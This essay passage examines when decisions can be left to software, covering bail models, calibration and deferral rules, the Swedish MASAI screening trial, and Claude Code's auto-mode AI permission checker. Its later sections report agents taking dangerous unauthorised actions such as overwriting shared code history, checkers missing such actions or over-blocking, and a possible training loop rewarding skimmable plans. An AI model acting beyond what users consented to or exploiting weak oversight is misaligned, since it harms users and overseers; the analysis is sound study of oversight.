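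Reserving decisions for people can also make those decisions less fair. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on bail cases in New York City. In their simulations, following the model's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the real gains could be smaller. But if the figures are even roughly right, reserving bail decisions for judges keeps people in jail unnecessarily.

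One reply is to let software advise and a person decide. This recovers the lost accuracy only if people follow the advice when it is right, and the more closely they follow it, the less of the decision the law keeps for them in practice.

A narrower law like California's works better. It requires a clinician only for decisions that hurt the patient, such as refusing treatment. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment, and its software would approve 850 and refuse 150. The software can approve the 850 immediately, while clinicians study the other 150. Apart from the wait, the requirement can't leave any of those 150 patients worse off, because the software would have refused them all. The insurer pays for the clinicians' time and for any treatment they approve by mistake. A bail law could similarly let software release defendants but leave detention to a judge, although the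 public would have to accept that software will sometimes release someone dangerous.

Some defenders of the view would accept the disadvantages of leaving a decision to people, as societies accept the expense of jury trials. That is easier to defend for a prison sentence, which expresses a community's judgement of what someone did, than for reading an eye photograph, which either shows disease or doesn't. A patient whose doctor missed the disease gains little from knowing whom to blame. The argument from legitimacy holds up best against this objection, because a legislature can look at the same figures and decide to delegate the decision to an AI system.

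### A person who only signs

When a law requires a person to make a decision, that person may do no more than sign it. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. Still, a doctor who has spent 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot explain the refusal to the patient and is only formally responsible for it.

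Experiments can measure how often people approve by habit, and lawmakers can make it harder to pass off such approvals as human decisions. The test in the SCHUFA ruling is how strongly a bank relies on the score, regardless of who signs the refusal. California law specifies what the clinician must consider, and British law counts a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. An inspector can check some of this by comparing the number of decisions with the time available. For example, a clinician who signs 150 refusals a day would need 25 hours to review them properly at ten minutes each.

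Other evidence is harder to interpret. If reviewers overturn only 1% of the software's refusals, they may be signing without reading the files, or 99% of the refusals may be correct. An inspector would have to reopen some of the files to find out. A legislature that can't pay for this kind of inspection would do better to ban the automated use or to permit it openly. Otherwise voters will believe that they have kept the decision for a person when the software is making it.

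## Can a system tell which cases it will get wrong?

Under a deferral rule, the software's confidence largely determines which files reach a loan officer. Even a careful officer can correct only those files. Routing case by case is therefore safe only if the software's confidence is lowest on the files it gets wrong.

### Error rate against the share of cases automated

Researchers test whether a system can tell which cases it will get wrong by using past cases with known answers. They rank the cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, then calculate the error rate if the system handled only the top tenth, the top two tenths, and so on. If the confidence figures are useful, the error rate rises as the automated share grows, because the system is more likely to be wrong on the cases it is less confident about. If they are useless, the error rate stays flat, and the cases left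 for people are effectively a random sample.

The error rate can also rise, and Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sets out when. Suppose a lender raises its confidence threshold from 80% to 90%. Its old accuracy was a weighted average:

old accuracy = w × (accuracy on files it still automates) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on files it now passes to officers),

where w is the share of the old automated files that stay automated. The stricter threshold therefore helps only if the software was less accurate on the files that leave than on those that stay. Say 1,000 files clear the 80% threshold and 800 of them also clear 90%. If the software gets 92% of those 800 right but 96% of the other 200, the change lowers its accuracy from 92.8% to 92%, and the officers have 200 more files to read. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone, and proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy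 if and only if there are none. A lender can look for these bands in old files before it delegates anything.

Even if a system's confidence ranks cases well, it may not allow much delegation. Doku used software to assign each of 10,000 hospital admissions to one of twelve care pathways that a statistical method had found in the records.

| Confidence threshold | Share of admissions automated | Accuracy on those |
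|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose with confidence at every level. But a hospital that wanted 93% accuracy could automate only about 300 of the 10,000 admissions. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how many admissions the hospital handles.

### A group hidden inside a good average

Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 loan files and reports 90% confidence in every one.

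| Applicants | Files | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 900 | 90% | 846 (94%) | 54 |
| Seasonal workers | 100 | 90% | 54 (54%) | 46 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) | 100 |

The software is perfectly calibrated overall, but for seasonal workers it does little better than a coin toss. The lender releases all 1,000 decisions if it sets the confidence threshold at 85%, and sends all 1,000 files to officers if it sets it at 95%. No threshold separates seasonal workers from the other applicants. An auditor who rechecked 100 files at random would expect to find about ten errors, which matches the confidence figures, and might well approve the system.

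The errors become visible only when someone splits the results by type of work. The lender could then correct the stated confidence to 94% for salaried applicants and 54% for seasonal workers. With the same 85% threshold, all the seasonal workers' files would go to officers, and the error rate on the automated files would fall from 10% to 6%.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the stated probability of an answer must equal how often that answer is right. This definition explains how software can pass one test and fail the other. If all cases form a single group, a system can pass by giving the overall average for every case. If each case has its own group, it must give the true probability for every case to pass. The usual test groups cases by the confidence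 the system reports, so it puts the salaried and seasonal applicants together.

They also prove that a deferral rule needs calibration fine enough to show where the person is better than the model and where the model is better. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer the groups of cases must be. This is a problem for supporters of trained rules, because a rule that could identify exactly where each party was right could make many of the decisions itself, and Nalisnick and colleagues remark that one could then disband the team of person and model.

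When a person relies on information that the system cannot observe, no amount of training data will let the system reliably identify the cases that person would judge better. Suppose the software is right on 85% of a batch of 100 files, regardless of the employer. An officer recognises the employer in half of the files and gets 99% of those right, but only 61% of the rest. The officer's average is 80%, so a rule that doesn't account for which employers the officer recognises would leave every file with the software, and 85 would be correct. Sending the officer the 50 files with familiar employers would raise the expected total to 92.

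### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. CoDoC, an early system published by Google DeepMind in 2023, learned from past readings when to rely on a diagnostic model's score and when to leave a scan to a clinician. On archived British mammograms, it cut false positives by a quarter compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. But a test on old scans can't show how radiologists behave once they know the software's score.

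The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this in a working screening programme in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

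*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The main result took two more years because it concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that result in January. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

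| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload, so the trial shows that this way of reading scans isn't much worse on that measure. It doesn't establish that the method reduces interval cancers, as the university's headline,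 "Fewer missed cancer cases", suggests.

Radiologists made every decision to clear or recall a woman. At least one radiologist read each scan, first without the software's marks and then, for scores of 8 and above, with marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them, according to Hernström and colleagues, who credit the radiologists' willingness to overrule the software for the low number of false alarms. The software failed to produce a score for 368 scans, for which the protocol called for the standard reading by two radiologists.

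In MASAI, the hospital left a modest decision to software, which was how much human attention each scan received. The software did this well. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) breaks down the results for the first 80,000 women by risk score.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found at screening | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
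| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

MASAI didn't test letting software alone clear every scan that scored 1 to 7, but the last row of the table suggests what would have happened. Radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings in the AI group, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. The table may make this look safer than it is, because it counts only cancers that radiologists found, and the radiologists could see the scores. They also used information that the software lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump.

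The software is less likely to give high scores to cancers that people miss. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version, in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers* reports a figure of 39.4% for interval cancers in Norwegian data. More than half of these cancers would therefore have gone to a single radiologist under the Swedish rule. Some of these weren't software errors, because the tumours weren't yet visible. Lång and colleagues note that only 20–30% of interval cancers look highly suspicious when doctors go back to the earlier scan. Still, the score would be a more useful safety check if it found more of the cancers that people overlook.

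MASAI also provides little evidence about hidden groups. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, against 40 in the standard group. Detection rose for the other tissue types, and the shortfall in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't record ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the score works equally well across ethnic groups. All the scans were taken on one make of machine and read at one centre, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

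The score's makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each level, but only 7.2% of the Swedish scans scored 10. If a tenth had, about 1,500 more women would have had a second radiologist look at their scan. The hospital had chosen the threshold, but how much it delegated also depended on how well the software matched the local population.

Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University. In November, England began a larger trial that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

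### When the cases change

The same kind of confidence score can work for one gap in a system's knowledge and fail for another. Doku showed this with software that predicts how many stars a viewer will give a film. Its confidence depended on how many ratings it already had for the viewer or the film. Doku tested the software on viewers who were new to it and, in a separate test, trained it on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The table shows the typical error, in stars, after the software withheld its least confident predictions.

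| Share withheld | New viewers, confidence from number of ratings | Later period, confidence from number of ratings | Later period, confidence from agreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

Withholding more predictions always reduced the error for new viewers. For the later period, withholding up to 10% of predictions reduced the error, but withholding more increased it, and withholding a quarter left a larger error than withholding none. Doku explains this by distinguishing missing data from missing context. The number of past ratings is a good guide to whether the software has enough data, but not to whether a viewer's taste has changed, so predictions for a viewer with hundreds of old ratings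 get high confidence even if that viewer's taste has changed.

These effects are small. Once withholding starts, the best and worst points in the middle column differ by at most 0.014 stars. That is still larger than the effect of withholding predictions at random, which kept the error between 1.024 and 1.028. Training five copies of the model and measuring how far they disagreed removed most of the problem. An inversion can also come from a badly built score, and that kind is easier to fix. On one set of advertising data, a hand-made formula put customers with low confidence ahead of those with medium confidence, and a simple model trained on the same data corrected the order.

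A lender could try to predict errors by training a second model on cases the first got badly wrong. Doku also tried this. Given one badly predicted rating and one ordinary one, the second model identified the bad one 71% of the time on the training data and 62% on later ratings, where guessing would give 50%. Despite this drop, choosing which predictions to withhold by estimated error worked better than choosing by the number of ratings, so an error predictor can be useful even if it is less accurate on new cases.

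The same worry applies to rules that learn when to defer, because they learn from past cases and past human answers. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) used a large set of eye-disease data to compare these rules with simpler methods that only estimate a model's uncertainty. Its hypothesis was that the simpler methods would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, since they don't learn a deferral strategy from one set of cases. It cautiously concludes that they are a promising choice.

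Fraud detection is a harder setting because criminals change their methods once a bank starts blocking them. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single deferral rule can handle this. Its two methods estimate how unfamiliar the current cases are and switch between deferral policies accordingly. In fraud-detection tests, both outperformed the best earlier methods and improved calibration. The idea is sensible, but the bank still depends on the system to detect when cases have become unfamiliar, and the system may miss a fraud designed to look like an ordinary payment.

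### When the person changes

A rule for sending cases to people can also go wrong because those people's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that treats a radiologist's accuracy as fixed will send them the same kinds of scan all morning despite this drop.

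One experiment tested how much accuracy is lost when a deferral rule ignores changes in a person's performance over time. A model sorted small photographs and could pass any of them to a simulated person, whose accuracy over 50 photographs followed the record of one of three real annotators. Compared with a standard rule that ignored time, a rule that learned a separate setting for each position in the sequence raised the share of photographs sorted correctly from 90.4% to 93.8% with the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.5% with the second, and from 93.9% to 94.9% with the third. The largest gain came with an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth photograph, because the second rule left more of the work to the model.

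Simulated people may be easier to predict than real ones, so Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers. A version of their method that tracked each annotator's recent record beat the standard rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though with only 200 answers from each annotator, the 0.8-point gain could be chance. They ran a similar test on chest X-rays, with a simulated doctor who tired during each working day. They measured the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a given condition above one without it, which rose from 0.792 to 0.837. They had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain.

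Feedback on the annotator's recent answers added little while the annotator followed the usual pattern. Withholding it lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. It helped more when the annotator's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, because the system had no other way to detect the change. Yet the system learns whether a person was right only on the cases it passes to that person. Once it stops deferring to a tired officer, it gets no sign that the officer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally passing the person a case to check.

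### Agents that can hand over a move

Language-model agents have to make this judgement repeatedly within a single task, usually without a trained deferral rule. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with a small maze game. The agent and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the agent could move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without a suggested direction. The agent had the full map, while the person saw only the surrounding squares. The researchers varied which figure started closer to the target.

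Each model first attempted 50 mazes alone. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Cohere's Command A+ solved all of them, Qwen 3.8 27B solved 49, and Command R, an older model, solved 11. Four of the researchers then played 480 games with the models. When the person's figure was no closer than the model's, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen always made the first move. When the person's figure was closer, they gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games, and Command A+ did so in 77.5%. Command R gave the person roughly 60–65% of moves regardless of whose figure was closer.

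This is good evidence that capable models can compare positions and share work accordingly, but much weaker evidence that they ask for help when they are about to fail. GPT 5.6 Sol never failed a maze alone, so its results can't show whether it foresees failure, and handing over the move saved the team two turns at most. Command R was the only model that often needed help, and its requests didn't match the times when the person was better placed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the weakest agents' requests for help are the least informative. The experiment can't settle the question because it tested only four models and the human players had designed it.

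No model handed over the first move without suggesting a direction. A person who receives a case with the agent's recommendation may follow it out of habit, so the decision may be less independent than it looks. Real tasks are also harder to judge than a maze, where the agent can count the steps to the target. An agent that has misunderstood an ambiguous request may not realize it needs to ask for clarification.

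### Where a lender could rely on confidence

MASAI tested its software in conditions about as favourable as a system for dividing up cases is likely to get. The scanners and the software version stayed the same throughout, and tumours don't change their appearance in response to screening. Biopsies confirmed which recalled women had cancer, and follow-up later revealed the cancers that screening had missed. The researchers could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if the AI group's detection rate had fallen too low.

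Misplaced confidence is harder to catch in lending, where borrowers can take a year to default. When a large employer closes, software trained on salary histories may score its former staff as confidently as before, because their histories haven't changed. A lender that handles 1,000 applications a month could decide 12,000 of them before it learned from repayment records that the software's confidence figures were no longer reliable. It could watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in missed first payments, and lower the software's limit while it investigates.

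Errors made with high confidence are harder to find, because a deferral rule sends officers only the doubtful files. To find these errors, the lender also has to send officers a random sample of the confident decisions and break the results down by group. In the earlier example, checking 5% of the 1,000 files would include about five seasonal workers, and two or three wrong decisions among them would look like bad luck. After a year at 1,000 files a month, the lender would have checked about 60 seasonal workers and found about 28 errors, too many to attribute to chance.

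Even then, the officers may share the software's mistakes, and refused applicants leave no repayment record to show whether the refusal was wrong. To measure those errors, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept the losses. It would also have to keep these loans small, since some of the borrowers would not be able to repay.

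## Do people guard the boundary better than an AI checker?

A lender that doubts its software's confidence figures could instead let loan officers choose which files to hand to the software. The officers would then have to know which files they are likely to get wrong. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared letting people choose which cases to hand over with letting the software choose, and found that people were much worse at it.

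Fügener and colleagues asked 449 crowdworkers to label 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. An image-recognition network got 77 right on its own. Some of the crowdworkers labelled every photograph themselves. Others could press a button to give a photograph to the network, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew how accurate the network was, and they earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was their own or the network's. To test delegation from the network to people, the researchers had 146 of the crowdworkers label every photograph, then calculated what would have happened if the network had passed each person the photographs on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

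| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the network | 74.0% |
| The network alone | 77.0% |
| The network, passing doubtful photographs to a person | 87.0% |
| Best possible split between the two | 89.9% |

Letting people delegate produced a gain small enough to be due to chance, and they still did worse than the network alone. When the network delegated, only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the network alone, even though the average person was less accurate than the network.

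Reluctance to give work to a machine does not seem to fully explain this result. In a second experiment, 453 crowdworkers rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 to 4. Some got no advice, others were advised to delegate unless they were fully certain, and for the rest the system applied that rule automatically. People delegated 13% of photographs without advice and about 34% with it, so they were willing to use the network. But their accuracy rose only from 74.8% without advice to 76.7% with it and 77.5% with the automatic rule, roughly what the network achieved alone.

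The better explanation is that people misjudged their own ability. Their certainty matched the difficulty of the easier photographs fairly well. But on the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people labelled correctly, certainty had almost nothing to do with difficulty, so people kept many they would get wrong instead of delegating them. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what you know. In a later experiment, people who saw the right answer after every photograph delegated no better than people who didn't.

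The conditions suited the network. The photographs came from the database it had learned from, and its average confidence, 76.9%, almost exactly matched its accuracy. When the researchers lowered the resolution, the network's accuracy fell to 54% and people averaged 48%. Letting the network delegate still raised the combined accuracy to about 63%, but only at the best threshold, which the researchers found afterwards. Loan officers may also know their own weaknesses better than the study's crowdworkers, who earned five cents a photograph.

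A person who approves an AI system's actions also has to notice the rare dangerous one among many harmless ones. This experiment didn't test that skill, and the best data on it come from programmers.

### How auto mode divides up the work

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent originally asked the user before every file edit and command by default, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and some users had turned the requests off.

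In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI checker takes over most approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit | The action goes ahead |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | The action goes ahead, and the user can review it later in the project's version history |
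| 3 | Everything else, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere | The AI checker decides |

The first two tiers work like the lender's €5,000 limit, because people chose the categories in advance. A model judges each case only in the third tier.

That judgement has two stages. A model first gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the answer is to block, the model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning it through before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager, meaning it had tried to help by doing something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

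| | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

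When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic found that the checker did worse on the overeager cases when it could also read the explanations and the results of earlier actions. A loan officer who reads the software's reasoning before confirming a refusal can be influenced by it.

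In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed change to shared code, and the agent overwrites part of the code's history. Asking for a clean-up isn't consent to overwriting the history, just as a lender's customer who asks for help with a missed payment hasn't agreed to a bigger loan. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

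Users should have an advantage over an AI checker because they know what they meant. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### What 1,053 testers approved

People's knowledge of what they meant helps only if they read the permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on whether people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The AI checker judged the same commands.

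Anthropic gives the totals, the 800 commands that only the checker stopped, and the 6 that only the testers stopped. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%.

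The table also shows that a habitual second look would add little. The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them (about 5%). Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the two tended to miss the same commands. At fifty requests a session, the testers would have had to answer more than 50,000 requests to stop those six commands.

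People who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after fifty or more requests refused it about 5% of the time, while the checker's refusal rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through fifty requests may have clicked faster from the start.

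The study has other weaknesses. The vendor ran it, but Anthropic commissioned it and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they didn't know which behaviour the study measured. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100% without finishing any work.

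The experiment compared the checker with people who clicked through commands out of habit, not people who reviewed them carefully. A programmer who reads each command before running it on a live customer database might well do better than 89% on commands as obvious as these, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

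Many users don't review the agent's commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run any or almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. For these users, an AI checker with a miss rate of 11% or 17% is a clear improvement because the alternative is no review.

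Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work. The gap suggests that people use their judgement when they consider a whole proposal, and much less when they are asked to approve one command after another. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself. Most permission requests are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too, and someone may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous.

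### Real sessions and harder cases

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

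These were real users with something to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when the two modes are equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. There is no sign that the flagging worked like this, but the two percentages can't rule it out. Users also choose their mode, and some probably switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. The comparison supports the checker, but less strongly than the experiment does.

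The checker's miss rate depends heavily on what it has to judge. In trials by Apollo Research, a British AI safety testing company, the checker missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions. No deployer can take any of these figures as its own error rate. A company whose staff give vague instructions should expect more misses than Anthropic's tests suggest.

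Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back, and a company's administrators can set a different default. But most people keep the defaults, so Anthropic has in effect made this boundary decision for many of its customers.

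### When a block isn't a refusal

Auto mode's misses were mostly about consent, so it matters whether AI checkers can judge consent. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this in October with 50 scenarios. Each scenario put the same operation in four situations, two where it was authorised and two where it wasn't. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund while it holds a valid delegation, but not after someone has withdrawn it. A checker that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong.

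Two of the eight checkers were right in all 160 test cases, which shows that some models can judge permission when they are given the policy and the evidence. Another, built to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, because a refund looks equally harmless with or without permission. Permission is harder to judge in a coding session, where the user's consent may be a vague sentence from an hour earlier.

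The preparation of the test also offers some evidence about careful human review. Three people with security experience independently read all 200 situations, including 40 that the researchers used only for setup, and agreed on 186. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, and the reviewers had a written guideline and no project to finish. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the approval of six out of seven dangerous commands.

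Jing and colleagues also found that a checker can stop dangerous actions without judging them. They asked a small model to write out the policy requirements and its evidence along with each decision. The model often gave answers that the system couldn't read, and the system blocked those actions by default. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden requests went through, but the model had refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because its answers were unreadable. The same fault blocked most legitimate work, and only 10 of the 80 authorised requests went through. When the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, the model still stopped every forbidden request and let through 71 of the authorised ones. Counting only the dangerous actions stopped would not have shown any difference between the two versions.

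In a larger test, the researchers combined checkers so that an action went ahead only if all of them approved it. The test used 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control rules, of which 767 were allowed and 448 forbidden. Safeguard is an OpenAI model for applying written policies.

| Checker | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Allowed requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 261 | 656 |
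| Small model, then large model | 1 | 648 |
| Large model | 1 | 757 |
| Large model, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the large model to the small one removed 260 wrong approvals and eight right ones. Adding Safeguard to the large model removed the one remaining wrong approval but vetoed 171 allowed requests. That could make sense for payments of a million euros, where one wrong approval may cost more than 171 delays, but it would be absurd for ordinary refunds. Jing and colleagues also warn that users who meet too many false refusals may disable the check or grant wider permissions.

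### Approving less, interrupting more

People can keep control of an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

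Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the AI. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, so a falling approval rate is no cause for alarm.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave a less favorable account of the same data, reporting that experienced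 users "don't intervene much more often".

Longer turns also contain more actions that a user could interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. If experienced users' turns are also more than twice as long, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action. This is only a rough comparison, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the tool.

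The same research found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This fits the finding that users reject many plans and few commands. Dividing the work this way is sensible, except that the danger is often in the execution. The user who wanted a clean-up had a safe plan, but the agent caused harm in the way it carried out that plan.

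Human involvement also becomes less common as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. The agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not be stopping at the right moments.

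### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see the same habits as a sign of damage. They argue that the way companies design and deploy agents wears down the people meant to oversee them. Users have to do their own jobs while supervising the agent's work. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As the agent does more of the work, users get less practice and become less able to spot mistakes. Bara makes the same point, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation in 1983.

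Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern about training, where developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could teach agents to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, and users would then check even less carefully. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility and have no experiment showing it.

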